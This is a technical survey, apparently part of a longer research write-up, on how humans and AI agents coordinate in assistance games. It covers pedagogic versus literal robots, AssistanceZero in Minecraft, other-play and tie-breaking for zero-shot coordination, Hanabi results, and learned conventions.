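In the button game, a human presses left or right to ask for 90 paperclips or 90 staples. The game has two equally good codes. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac don't analyse it, so the derivation below is ours.

A human acting alone presses the buttons at random, so the literal robot learns nothing and usually makes 50 of each item. Any mistakes it makes are equally likely after left and after right, so both buttons are worth the same to the pedagogic human, and she also presses at random. The pragmatic robot therefore faces the same situation as the literal robot and makes 50 of each, which earns the pair 50. Adding more levels of reasoning does not change this result.

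Noise can't help in the button game because the pedagogic human has no preference between the buttons. In the block game, she had a small preference that a high enough β_H could magnify. Here both buttons remain best for both goals, so the game is an extreme case of split leverage. A planner like that of Malik and colleagues would find a code that earns 90 points, but two separate copies of it might find opposite codes. Reasoning level by level gives the human and the robot consistent policies without prior contact, but earns 40 points less.

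In *Optimal Cooperative Inference*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2017) prove a result that explains the difference between the two games. They study a teacher and a learner who choose and interpret signals in proportion to their probabilities. The process starts from a table with a row for each signal and a column for each goal. Each entry is 1 if the signal fits the goal and 0 otherwise. The teacher divides each column by its sum, which gives the probability of each signal for each goal. The learner divides each row by its sum, which gives the probability of each goal after each signal. The teacher and learner then repeat both steps.

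If there are as many signals as goals and the priors are equal, this process leads to perfect communication exactly when there is only one way to match each goal with a different signal that fits it. In the block game, up doesn't fit A, so side has to mean A and up has to mean B. The learner's belief in A after a side block rises from 2/3 to 4/5 to 6/7 and approaches 1. (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's method needs only one round because their pedagogic human always takes her best action.) In the button game, both buttons fit both goals, so there are two possible matchings and every probability stays at one half.

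A shared habit could break this symmetry. Suppose both parties know that 60% of people who want paperclips press left and 60% of people who want staples press right. The literal robot then usually follows the majority's code, so a rational pedagogic human always uses it. The pragmatic robot is then certain what she wants, and the pair earns 90.

Less decisive reasoners gain less from the same habit. Wang, Paranamana and Shafto (2018), in *Generalizing the theory of cooperative inference*, show that the repeated division preserves certain ratios in the starting table. For two signals and two goals, the ratio is the product of the entries in one matching of signals to goals divided by the product of the entries in the other. Each row and column in the table for the 60% habit already adds up to 1, so the division leaves the table unchanged, and the learner guesses the right goal only 52% of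 the time.

In *A mathematical theory of cooperative communication*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019) add a parameter λ for how strongly each party favours its best option. They raise every entry in the starting table to the power λ before the division begins. If λ is 5, the 60% habit becomes 88%. Mutual reasoning can therefore strengthen a habit but can't create one. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac similarly say that, in their method, the human acting alone provides the model of what stands out.

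The two parties must also start from nearly the same habit. Wang, Wang and colleagues prove that for a fixed λ, sufficiently small differences between the parties' assumptions lead to only small differences between their final plans. But near an even split, a high λ means the differences in assumptions must be very small for this to hold. If λ is 100, a human who thinks that 51% of people press left for paperclips will do so 98% of the time. A robot that puts the figure at 49% will be 98% confident that a left press means staples.

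## How people demonstrate, and robots fitted to recorded behaviour

Mutual reasoning can strengthen a habit, but someone first has to find out which habits people have. Recordings of their behaviour could show how many people press left for paperclips, whether a walker with two equally short routes chooses at random, and whether she chooses differently when she knows that a learner is watching.

### Doing a task and showing it

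In *Showing versus Doing* (2016), Ho, Littman and colleagues compared people who were only performing a task with people who were demonstrating it. For their first experiment, they recruited 60 people online and dropped one with incomplete data. Participants moved through a grid with three possible goals, marked %, # and &, and knew which one held the reward. The "do" group earned a bonus for reaching it, while the "show" group's bonus depended on how well a partner did after watching their moves.

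To reach &, a participant could go right and then up, or up and then right. Both routes are equally good for someone who only wants the reward, but moving right first also fits the goal #, so going up first is a clearer sign of &. Ho and colleagues counted how often people entered the goal from the more informative side, in three attempts at each of the two goals where the side mattered. The "do" group did so in 35% of attempts (an average of 1.05 out of three) and the "show" group in 61% (1.82 out of three, p < 0.001).

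The instruction changed about a quarter of the choices, and the "show" group still took a less informative route 39% of the time. The choice also depended on the goal. Across both groups, people used the informative side on 58% of attempts at goal % and 38% of attempts at goal &, so no single tie-breaking probability fits both goals.

Ho and colleagues tested a model in which a pedagogic human chooses each path with probability proportional to a literal observer's belief in the true goal after seeing that path, raised to a power α. If one route would leave the observer 80% sure and another 50% sure, the human takes the first 62% of the time at α = 1 and 91% of the time at α = 5. For the goal #, the model predicted no difference between the groups, but participants in the "show" group changed direction more than once in an average of 0.83 of their three attempts, compared with 0.26 in the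 "do" group. Ho and colleagues noticed this only when they looked at the paths, and suggest that people may swerve to make their final approach look more direct.

The second experiment also had 60 participants, two of whom Ho and colleagues excluded. The goal was worth 10 points and white tiles carried no penalty. Orange, purple and cyan tiles could each be safe or deduct 2 points, which gives eight possible sets of rewards. Participants knew which colours were safe. The "show" group received their own points plus the points another person earned on a different grid after watching them. Since extra steps carried no penalty, a detour over safe tiles earned as much as the direct route.

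| | Do | Show |
|---|---|---|
| Variety of coloured tiles visited (entropy) | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Share of visits on coloured tiles, after the first one | 82% | 87% |
| Average number of returns to an earlier square | 0.10 | 1.38 |

All three differences are significant (p < 0.01), though only the last is large. People who were showing sometimes looped back and forth over safe colours, which almost nobody did otherwise. The groups didn't differ significantly in points won (p = 0.80), so the demonstrators seem to have lost few or no points by signalling. A standard IRL algorithm, which didn't account for teaching, also recovered the rewards better from the "show" group's paths.

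In both experiments, the actions already had a natural meaning. Someone who walks over orange tiles is probably not afraid of orange tiles, and a teacher can exaggerate that behaviour. The buttons for paperclips and staples have no such meaning, so these experiments don't show which code people would use for them.

Later work from the same group includes *Communication in Action* (2021), in which Ho, Cushman and colleagues explain how people plan and interpret demonstrations intended as communication. In the group's *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations* (2018), researchers told people watching the earlier recordings either that the demonstrator meant to communicate or that she didn't. Observers learned more when she had meant to communicate, and also when they believed that she had. People therefore seem to benefit from assuming that a demonstrator is teaching them, at least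 when the demonstrator is human.

### When the robot is wrong about being taught

A robot that assumes a person is teaching may not gain from that assumption. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) asked whether it is worse to treat someone who is only doing a task as a teacher, or to treat a teacher as someone who is only doing a task. In their example, a robot watches a person choose between grass and pavement to learn whether walking on the grass is allowed. If it is allowed, a person who is only doing the task chooses each half the time, while a teacher always chooses the grass. Suppose the robot initially considers both possibilities equally likely, then sees the person take the pavement. A literal robot, which assumes the person is only doing the task, now believes with probability 2/3 that grass is forbidden. A pragmatic robot, which assumes the person is teaching,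 becomes certain that it is forbidden, and this certainty is unjustified if the person was choosing at random.

Milli and Dragan proved a ranking that holds in every game where both parties receive the same reward. Let U(human, robot) be the pair's expected reward, and call the person acting alone a doer:

U(teacher, pragmatic) ≥ U(teacher, literal) ≥ U(doer, literal) ≥ U(doer, pragmatic)

The first inequality holds because the pragmatic robot is a best response to the teacher, and the last holds because the literal robot is a best response to the doer. The middle one assumes only that a teacher does at least as well with a literal robot as a doer would, which is weaker than assuming that she teaches optimally.

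Milli and Dragan conclude that the literal robot is the safer choice. The block game from the previous section shows what this means in practice. Take a prior of 20% on goal A and perfectly rational parties. The literal robot always ends up completing B, while the pragmatic robot always plays side. The average rewards are these:

| | Literal robot | Pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 1.6 | 2.0 |
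| Doer | 1.6 | 1.2 |

The pragmatic robot does worse in the worst case, as the theorem requires, but the theorem doesn't settle which robot does better on average. Here either mistake lowers the reward by 0.4, so the pragmatic robot does better on average if over half of the people teach. For a prior b below 1/3, the break-even share of teachers is (1 − 3b)/(1 − b), which is 14% when b is 30% and 98% when b is 1%. A designer choosing between the robots therefore needs data on how common teachers are.

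Milli and Dragan looked for such evidence in the coloured-tile recordings. They set both robots to treat the eight sets of rewards as equally likely at the start, and measured how often each robot's top guess was right. The pragmatic robot used a published model of human teaching, fitted to the recorded demonstrations. It did significantly worse with the "do" group than the literal robot did with the "show" group, in line with the theorem. More surprisingly, the literal robot also did slightly better than the pragmatic one with the "show" group, though not significantly. On these data, a designer could use the literal robot for everybody without losing accuracy.

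The pragmatic robot did better than the literal one with simulated teachers who followed the model exactly, so real teachers must differ from the model in some way that affects the robots' performance. Some people in the "show" group may not have been teaching. Milli and Dragan found that the doing model fitted 89.7% of the "do" group better than the teaching model did, but the teaching model was the better fit for only 70.0% of the "show" group. When they simulated a population in which 70% of people were teaching, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed.

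Milli and Dragan also tried a model in which people switch between teaching and doing from one action to the next. An even mixture fit the "show" group best as a whole, but individuals varied widely. In simulation, the pragmatic robot was 97% accurate when everyone used the even mixture and 90% accurate when each person had their own. Even 90% would have put it ahead of the literal robot, so the mixtures don't fully explain the pragmatic robot's poor result with real people. Milli and Dragan attribute the rest of the shortfall to deviations that nobody has identified.

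A better model of people might seem to be the remedy, but when Milli and Dragan gave the pragmatic robot the mixture model, which predicted the demonstrations far better, its guesses didn't improve. They point out that predicting actions and inferring goals are different tasks. In their illustration, people with goal 1 take action 1 twice and action 2 once, while people with goal 2 take action 2 twice and action 3 four times. One model matches these frequencies exactly. Another swaps the frequencies of actions 2 and 3 for goal 2, which makes the data four times less likely. Yet if both goals have equal priors, the worse predictor assigns a higher joint probability to the nine true goals, 4/27 (0.148) against 1/8 (0.125). (The paper prints the first figure with an exponent that is one too high, which would reverse the result.)

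This example depends on a mistaken prior. The prior treats the goals as equally common, but goal 2 accounts for six of the nine demonstrations, and the worse predictor's error happens to compensate for this. With the correct prior, the better predictor scores 0.148 and the worse one 0.128. The eight sets of rewards in the tile experiment were presumably about equally common, so a wrong prior probably doesn't explain that result.

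Lazarski and Fernández Fisac respond to the concern about sensitivity by judging a strategy on how much control it gives the person. They argue that a pragmatic robot is more responsive to her actions, even if its model of her is wrong, and so gives her more control over the outcome. In the block game, the pragmatic robot always plays side, but she still gains control because its move no longer cancels her choice.

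Their evidence for this is proofs and calculations for the block game. Milli and Dragan have a general theorem and recordings of people, but they measured how often the robot guessed the reward, which is different from control. The two positions are compatible. A doer who gets the wrong shape from the pragmatic robot could have got the right one by playing up, if she had known that.

### Training a robot on recorded builders

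A designer who can't tell whether people will teach can record them and train the robot to respond to whatever they do. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) did this in a version of the video game Minecraft. A person builds a house in a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 locations, and an assistant helps without seeing the plan. Each location can hold one of ten block types, counting air. Both parties receive a reward of 1 for each correct placement or removal of a block and −1 for each incorrect one. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, whereas earlier studies of assistance games had fewer than 20.

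Many building orders in this task earn the same total reward, because a correct block earns 1 whenever it is placed. If we ignore walking distance, ten blocks can be placed in 3,628,800 equally good orders. In principle, a builder and an assistant could share a code in which the order of the blocks indicates what the rest of the house looks like. Real builders don't know any such code, but an assistant can learn from their habits, such as outlining a foundation before filling it in.

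Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people building houses in 18 sessions. In half the sessions, an experienced player helped without seeing the plan or talking to the builder. The researchers compared eight models of the builder. Two came from reinforcement learning and assumed people pursue reward more or less optimally. Three imitated the recordings, and three used a method called piKL, which combines imitation with planning. The table gives the main versions. Lower cross-entropy means the model better predicted what people did when building alone.

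| Model of the builder | Cross-entropy | House built after 5 minutes | House built after 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method | 12.23 | 96% | 100% |
| AlphaZero, reinforcement learning with planning | 6.85 | 97% | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 17% | 71% |
| Imitation with planning (piKL) | 1.98 | 44% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 42% | 95% |

If these figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, piKL assigned people's actual moves a typical probability of about 14%, and the PPO model about 5 in a million. The reward-seeking models built much faster than people and predicted people's next moves poorly. Pure imitation predicted the moves best but built too slowly, probably because small errors accumulated. Laidlaw and colleagues chose piKL, which predicted moves nearly as well as pure imitation and built at about the same speed as people.

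The next step was to train an assistant for a fixed builder. PPO did badly because most of the blocks the assistant placed in its first attempts were wrong and lost points, so it learned to build almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates predicting the plan from choosing actions. One neural network takes the session history as input and outputs a proposed action for the assistant, an estimate of future reward, the probable block type at each location in the finished house, and the builder's probable next action. The assistant then searches ahead by repeatedly simulating an action, sampling the builder's reply from the network's prediction, and estimating the reward from the predicted house. During training, the program has access to the real plan and the builder's real moves, and uses them to correct the network's predictions.

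With an imitation-based builder, the best PPO assistant contributed 7% of the house and AssistanceZero contributed 27%. AssistanceZero also reduced the builder's own placements and removals from 200 to 158. With the piKL builder, AssistanceZero reduced them from 245 to 179, while an assistant that imitated the human helper reduced them only to 241.

Laidlaw and colleagues also trained an assistant for each of the eight builders and tested it with all the others. The assistants trained for the two reward-seeking builders did worst, and those trained for piKL builders did best. This result is the most direct evidence for fitting the model to recordings, but the builders were simulated.

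In the user study, 16 people each built one house five times, first as practice and then in four conditions whose order varied. They didn't know which assistant they had.

| Assistant | Average helpfulness rating, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|
| Imitation of the human helper | 1.7 ± 0.3 |
| AssistanceZero | 3.1 ± 0.4 |
| Human expert | 4.0 ± 0.5 |

The ranges are 90% confidence intervals. Participants also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone (one-sided test, p < 0.05). They were impressed by how it learned from corrections. When someone broke one or two wrong blocks, it often removed the other wrong ones itself. But the study compared ways of training an assistant, and every participant who used AssistanceZero had the version trained for piKL, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit with real people came from the choice of builder model.

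### Why fix the human's half

Laidlaw and colleagues give two reasons for working with a fixed model of the human. The first is computational. They credit *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning*, by Shah and colleagues (2020), with the result that finding the best response to a fixed human policy is a single-agent planning problem, a POMDP, because the human becomes part of the robot's environment. The second is accuracy. An assistant that misunderstands how people communicate may do badly with them, and earlier models based on planning can differ a lot from real behaviour. According to Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, the main finding of the 2020 paper is that assistants satisfy people's preferences better than traditional reward learning does.

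Neither reason is an argument that an optimal policy pair would be worse, and Laidlaw and colleagues don't compare their assistant with one half of such a pair. The coordination problem is such an argument, because nobody has told the person her half of the optimal pair. Once the human policy is fixed, the robot may still have several best responses, but it can pick any of them without loss, like the walker who goes north or east alone. It could still do badly if the person it meets doesn't behave like the model.

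Fixing the policy also takes away some of the human's flexibility. Laidlaw and colleagues' formal definition lets the builder respond only to the current state and her goal, not to anything she has concluded about the assistant. In practice, they used a model with a memory of earlier moves because they found that it predicted people better. Such a model can also represent a mixture of different kinds of people.

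### People who use the other code

In the button game, suppose a designer records many users and finds that a share q of them press left for paperclips and right for staples. If the robot ignores the buttons, every user gets 50. If it follows the recorded code, users who share that code get 90 and everyone else gets 0 every time. Following the code gives a higher average when q is above 5/9, but it leaves the remaining users worse off than if the robot had ignored the buttons.

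| Share using the majority's code | Average if the robot follows it | Change for the majority | Change for everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 54 | +40 | −50 |
| 75% | 67.5 | +40 | −50 |
| 90% | 81 | +40 | −50 |

At 60%, the designer gains 4 points on average by making 40% of users lose everything. Training for the highest average reward leads to this choice automatically. A designer who prioritized the worst-off user would ignore the buttons as long as anyone used the other code.

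The estimate of q can also be wrong. If five people each use one of the two codes, at least three of them (60%) must use the same one, and 60% is already above 5/9. A designer who took five recordings at face value would therefore always follow one of the codes, even if the population were evenly divided and the robot then earned 45 instead of 50. With a recorded share of 60%, it takes about 330 people for the one-sided 95% lower confidence limit to exceed 5/9. Laidlaw and colleagues also had five people, four of them men and four with Minecraft experience, but mistakes matter less in their task. A builder makes hundreds of moves, so the assistant can work out what kind of builder she is, and she can break a block that it got wrong. The robot can't tell from a single button press which code a person is using.

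The setting in which the designer records people matters as well. In the first experiment by Ho and colleagues, most people who were showing the task took the informative route, but only a minority of those who were just doing it did. A robot fitted to the people doing the task would have predicted the wrong route for most of those showing it. The Minecraft recordings suggest a much smaller shift. A model trained only on people building alone was slightly worse at predicting people with a helper than a model trained on people with a helper (cross-entropy of 2.15 against 2.06). However, that helper was a human expert, and people may treat a machine differently once they have seen how it reacts. A user who gets staples when she wanted paperclips can press the other button next time without losing anything, and the robot's fixed model of her is then out of date.

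## Partners trained separately: choosing a policy pair by symmetry

A designer who has no recordings of the people a robot will meet can't fit the robot to their habits. Two carmakers have the same difficulty if their vehicles will share a road and neither has seen the other's. Zero-shot coordination is the problem of getting such partners to cooperate at their first meeting, when they can't agree on a convention beforehand or adapt to each other. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) introduced it in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* by asking which learning algorithm several designers should all use if they must build their agents separately. The designers can agree on the algorithm, but not on the policies it produces.

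The usual algorithm is self-play, in which an agent trains with a copy of itself. The copies can settle on any convention that works, and a separate training run may settle on a different one. Researchers measure the resulting loss in score with cross-play, in which they pair agents from separate runs and compare their score with the self-play score.

### Ten levers

In Hu and colleagues' main example, two strangers each pull one of ten levers without seeing the other's choice. If both pull the same lever, they receive a reward of 1.0 for any of nine levers and 0.9 for the tenth. If they pull different levers, they receive nothing. The players share no names for the levers, so they can distinguish the levers only by their rewards.

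Self-play agents settle on one of the nine levers and earn 1.0 with their own copies. Each run is equally likely to settle on any of the nine, so two agents from different runs match with probability 1/9 and earn about 0.11 on average. Both agents can identify the tenth lever because it is the only one that pays 0.9. If both pull it, they earn 0.9 every time.

Choosing at random among the nine is still an equilibrium. If the partner pulls the tenth lever with probability p and spreads the rest evenly, pulling the tenth lever earns 0.9p on average and pulling any other earns (1 − p)/9. The tenth is better only if p is above 1/9.1, or about 11%. A partner who chooses at random among all ten levers pulls it only 10% of the time, so a player who starts from a random partner and reasons level by level, as the pragmatic robot in the block game did, will never choose the tenth lever. Hu and colleagues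 had tried level-by-level reasoning on a card game without success, which they say is unsurprising because it is certain to fail in the lever game.

### Averaging over relabellings

Other-play, their solution, trains an agent to do well with partners who may have named everything differently. A relabelling φ renames the states, observations and actions of a game in a way that leaves its probabilities and rewards unchanged. In the lever game, φ can shuffle the nine equal levers in any way but must leave the tenth alone. If J is the expected reward of a policy pair and Φ is the set of all relabellings, other-play looks for the pair (π₁, π₂) that maximises

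J_OP(π₁, π₂) = average over φ in Φ of J(π₁, φ(π₂)).

In practice, the training program gives each agent its own randomly relabelled version of the game in every episode. An agent that always pulls its third lever then earns 1/9 on average, because its partner's third lever could be any of the nine. An agent that pulls the tenth lever earns 0.9.

Hu and colleagues prove that J_OP equals the reward the parties earn when each plays an even mixture of all relabelled versions of its policy. They argue that a designer without shared labels can't favour one version over another, so a stranger will in effect face this mixture. They conclude from this that no other algorithm would earn more if all the designers adopted it.

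Other-play gives a disappointing result when the human uses two buttons to request paperclips or staples. Swapping the names of the buttons leaves every reward unchanged, so the swap belongs to Φ. After a random swap, the robot is equally likely to see left or right whatever the human wants, so no code can convey information. The best value under other-play is therefore 50, which the robot earns by ignoring the buttons. This problem does not arise in the office game, because its symmetry exchanges paperclips and staples everywhere, including in what the human makes, and the natural code stays the same under this exchange. Other-play would therefore choose the natural code and earn the full 69.3.

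A human can do better than 50 with an unambiguous signal, even if it carries a larger penalty. *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) uses a game in which Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob must guess which. A right guess earns 10 and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can switch a light on or off without penalty, show Bob the animal for a penalty of 3, or end the game for a reward of 1. The two codes that use the light to signal the animal each earn 10 in self-play, −10 when strangers use opposite codes, and 0 under other-play. Showing the animal earns 7 with any partner, so it is the best choice under other-play. By the same reasoning, the human in the button game should be willing to accept a penalty of up to 40 to show the robot a paperclip.

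### When several policies survive

Relabelling doesn't always leave a single best policy pair. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, found that the original optimality argument has a gap because it assumes there is always one. In their formal version of the setting, each designer trains a policy pair on a randomly relabelled copy of the game, then supplies one agent to play with the other designers' agents.

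The counterexample is a game with two levers and two rounds. In each round, both players choose a lever, and they earn 1 if they match and lose 1 if they don't. They see each other's first choice before the second round. Without shared labels for the levers, they can only choose at random in the first round, which earns 0 on average. If they match, they have a lever in common, and they can guarantee another match by both repeating their choice or both switching to the other lever. If they don't match, they choose at random again. Each rule earns 0.5 on average over the two rounds, and each is optimal under other-play.

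Other-play removes the arbitrary choice of lever, but it still leaves an arbitrary choice between repeating and switching. A player who repeats and a player who switches will always fail in the second round after matching in the first, so together they earn −0.5. If half of all training runs learn each rule, partners from separate runs earn 0 on average.

To settle this choice, Treutlein and colleagues add a tie-breaking function, which gives every policy pair a number. Each designer trains several candidates with other-play and keeps the one with the highest number. The function has to rank equivalent policies equally however the game is labelled, and it must always have a single winner. Their practical version works as follows:

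1. Play many episodes with a candidate and record the histories.
2. Rewrite each history without its labels, so that the first lever a player pulls becomes 0 and the next new one becomes 1. After a match, a player who repeats produces 0, 0 and a player who switches produces 0, 1.
3. Feed the rewritten histories to a neural network with random weights, which turns each one into a number, and take the average.

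The network works because every designer generates its weights from the same random seed. All of them therefore get the same ranking, though it isn't based on any information about good play. Treutlein and colleagues prove that other-play with a suitable tie-breaking function is optimal in their setting, and that no designer gains by abandoning it if the others keep using it. They also prove that the best achievable value is the other-play value. A tie-breaking function can therefore raise the average in the two-round game from 0 to 0.5, but it can't raise the value of the button game above 50.

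In their experiments they trained 320 policies for each of two small games and let each designer choose among up to 32. Agents trained with plain other-play often failed with strangers, while those chosen by the tie-breaking function came close to the theoretical optimum. More candidates helped because they made a designer more likely to have one that follows the preferred rule. If each rule is equally common and the ranking has no errors, the probability that none of a designer's K candidates follows that rule is (½)ᴷ. The average score between strangers is then ½(1 − 2¹⁻ᴷ)², which is 0.13 for two candidates, 0.38 for four and 0.49 for eight.

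Treutlein and colleagues are nevertheless unhappy with their own solution, because it relies on a shared random seed, the kind of arbitrary agreement that zero-shot coordination was supposed to rule out. They would accept a tie-break based on a bias that designers already share, such as a preference for simple rules, which would favour repeating over switching.

Coordination is harder in their other game, where one player has an extra task in a third round. This makes the players distinguishable, and after a failed first round they can match for certain if one switches lever and the other stays. But separately trained partners may disagree about who should switch. If they disagree half the time, they average 0 in that round, the same as if they chose at random. Treutlein and colleagues think it more sensible for both to choose at random, although no optimal solution to their formal problem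 does so. Treutlein and colleagues also propose that designers share only high-level ideas and no seeds, parameters or code, but admit that this boundary is vague.

### Hanabi, then and now

The main test of other-play was Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own. They give a limited number of hints about colour or number and try to build five coloured stacks in order, for at most 25 points. Renaming the colours leaves the game unchanged, so Hu and colleagues used colour permutations as their relabellings. They trained 12 agents with each method, varying the network and the random seed. The table gives their 2020 results, which are now mainly of historical interest.

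| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Standard self-play method | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| With other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| With an extra task of predicting which cards are playable | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| With both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Other-play barely lowered self-play scores and greatly raised cross-play scores. One pair of agents trained by self-play had failed to coordinate because a hint of the fifth colour meant "discard your first card" to one and "play your second card" to the other. Other-play prevents codes that depend on a particular colour, but it still allows a code in which any colour hint means "play your fifth card", and one other-play agent learned this code. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that the simpler method's remaining gap of over 8 points between self-play and cross-play may come from such ties between equally good codes rather than from poor training.

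Twenty members of a board game club also each played one game with the best other-play agent and one with an earlier self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. In the 20 comparisons on the same deck, the score with the other-play agent was higher in 15 and equal in two. This is encouraging, although the theory was written for partners who, unlike these players, don't share names for the colours.

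By 2025 a simpler method had almost closed the gap between self-play and cross-play scores in two-player Hanabi. Forkel and colleagues added an unusually large bonus for random behaviour to a standard learning algorithm, then removed the randomness after training by always taking the most likely action. They prove that with a large enough bonus, an idealised version of the learner reaches the same policy pair from any starting point, and that every relabelling leaves this pair unchanged. Unlike other-play, the method doesn't require the designer to list the symmetries. Raising the bonus coefficient from 0.01 to 0.05 increased the cross-play score from 15.45 to 24.45, above the previous best of 24.30, while the self-play score fell from 24.51 to 24.48.

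The bonus can also remove useful behaviour. If showing the animal reduces the reward by 8 instead of 3, it still earns 2 when Bob guesses correctly, compared with 1 for ending the game. But a bonus large enough to stop the arbitrary light codes also makes Bob's guesses unreliable, so Alice learns to end the game. In Yokai, another cooperative card game, agents did as well with strangers as with their training partners only when the bonus was so large that they learned little.

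All these cross-play scores might depend on agents sharing the same code. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026) tested this for other-play in Yokai by varying details such as the network and the learning-rate schedule. The team built 22 implementations and discarded the 11 that played poorly with their own copies. Agents from different implementations averaged 4.85, against 4.89 for agents from the same one. This makes shared code less of a concern, but only for one algorithm in one game. One team also chose all the variations, and implementations from independent teams might differ more.

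Better algorithms don't help agents coordinate when nothing distinguishes the options. Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*, asked two agents to choose the same card out of five interchangeable ones. With other-play, they matched 20% of the time, which is chance. The researchers then let each agent see where its partner was looking during seven preparatory steps, and trained it to direct its own attention to cards its partner would look at. Agents trained separately now matched 82% of the time, but fell back to chance when they could no longer see their partner's attention. An early glance can serve the same purpose as the first pull in the two-round lever game, because it gives the pair a card in common.

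The method also helped in a cooking game that resembles an assistance game because only one agent knows the recipe. Separately trained partners averaged 132 points with it and 117 with other-play alone, although the uncertainty in the second figure is about 11 points. Benintendi and colleagues tested only artificial partners. The human in the button game presses once and has no time to negotiate, but the robot wouldn't need the button press if it could see her glance at a pile of paperclips.

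### Partners who share words

Most people do share labels, such as which button is the left one, and they can coordinate on options that stand out for reasons unrelated to the payoff. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can do this too. The models answered multiple-choice questions from earlier experiments with people in Amsterdam and Nottingham that ask players to choose the same answer as an unknown partner. They did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones, where they tended to prefer central options. Asking them to choose the answer most culturally relevant to humans raised their performance to the human level or above.

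More reasoning didn't help. One model often argued at length and then chose the first option on the list, although the researchers had shuffled the options. A partner who saw the options in a different order would have chosen something else, so the model was relying on a label the two didn't share, the option's position in the list. Other-play discourages this mistake by relabelling the games during training.

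It is safer to state the convention than to hope that both parties find the same option obvious. In Hu and Sadigh (2023), in *Language Instructed Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Coordination*, a person describes the convention in a sentence before training starts. A language model reads the sentence and a short description of the situation, and gives each action a a probability p(a). The agent then chooses the action with the highest value of

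Q(a) + λ log p(a),

where Q(a) is the reward it expects from the action and λ sets the weight of the instruction. When two actions tie on reward, the sentence decides between them.

Hu and Sadigh first tried this on a game in which Alice sees which of five numbered balls are worth collecting and says a number to Bob, who can't see their values. At least 120 codes work, because any one-to-one matching of numbers to balls will do. With the instruction "I should select the same number as my partner", all ten training runs learned the obvious code, in which Bob takes the ball whose number Alice says. Ordinary training reached perfect scores, but with codes that a person would struggle to guess.

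In the button game, the instruction would have to make the robot choose an action that at first earns less. While the human still presses at random, making 90 paperclips earns 45 on average and making 50 of each item earns 50. Suppose the sentence is "left means paperclips", and after a left press the language model assigns 80% probability to making paperclips and 10% to each alternative. The instruction then raises the score of paperclips relative to the mixture by λ ln 8, or about 2.1λ, so λ must be above about 2.4 to outweigh the difference of 5. Once the robot follows the sentence, the human does best to press left for paperclips, and making paperclips after a left press earns 90. Neither partner now gains by abandoning the code, so the designer can reduce λ to zero.

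Hu and Sadigh also trained Hanabi agents to follow either of two conventions, one using colour hints to mark cards to play and the other using number hints. Renaming the colours changes neither convention, and the two score almost equally well, so symmetry offers little basis for choosing between them. Ten people each played with an ordinary agent, with one instructed agent whose convention they didn't know, and with the other instructed agent after reading its instruction.

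| Partner | Average score | Games lost |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 9.80 | 5 of 10 |
| Instructed agent, convention not told | 7.80 | 6 of 10 |
| Instructed agent, convention told | 18.70 | 1 of 10 |

The last two rows cover the same two agents, so the difference comes from what the people knew. A lost game scores zero in this experiment. Without those games, the averages are 19.6, 19.5 and 20.8, so knowing the convention helped mainly by preventing misunderstandings that lost the game. There were only ten players, and the standard errors range from 2.2 to 3.4 points, but the effect is large. The ordinary agents also scored 23.77 with agents from other training runs, so agents can agree almost perfectly with each other and still confuse people.

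A robot that tells its users "left means paperclips" earns 90 with everyone who follows that rule. The 5/9 threshold for beating a robot that ignores the buttons still applies, but people who would otherwise have used the opposite code can now follow the rule.

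## Learning a shared convention over repeated rounds

A user who is never told the rule for the buttons can still develop a shared code with the robot if the two interact often enough to learn from their results. Craig Boutilier studied this kind of learning in the 1990s, and the 2016 footnote that deferred the coordination problem refers to his work.

### Two agents, two sides

In *Learning Conventions in Multiagent Stochastic Domains using Likelihood Estimates*, a 1996 paper that went online later, Boutilier (2013) considers two agents who each move left or right at the same time. They earn 1 if they end up in the same place and 0 otherwise. The game has two optimal joint actions, both left and both right. It also has an equilibrium in which each agent chooses by tossing a coin. Neither agent can do better by changing strategy alone, because left and right are equally likely to match the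 other's coin toss, but they earn only 0.5 on average.

In another version, each move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise takes the agent to the wrong side. Two agents who both aim left end up together if both succeed or both fail, which has probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. If they aim for opposite sides, they end up together only if one succeeds and the other fails, which has probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. Agents who choose sides by tossing coins still earn 0.5 on average.

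Both agents can work all this out and still not know which side to choose. Boutilier divides the solutions into communication, where agents tell each other what they intend to do; convention, where a designer imposes a rule such as driving on the right; and learning, where agents learn to coordinate by playing repeatedly. A robot that announces "left means paperclips" uses communication to impose a convention.

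In fictitious play, one of the simplest learning methods, each agent counts how often the other has made each move, treats these frequencies as the probabilities of the other's next move, and plays a best response. Suppose moves never fail, each agent can see the other's moves, and all counts start at one. The table shows what happens if the agents first choose different sides.

| Round | A's counts of B's moves (left, right) | B's counts of A's moves (left, right) | What they do | Reward |
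|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | Both toss a coin; A goes left, B goes right | 0 |
| 2 | 1, 2 | 2, 1 | A goes right, B goes left | 0 |
| 3 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | Both toss a coin again | 0 or 1, equally likely |

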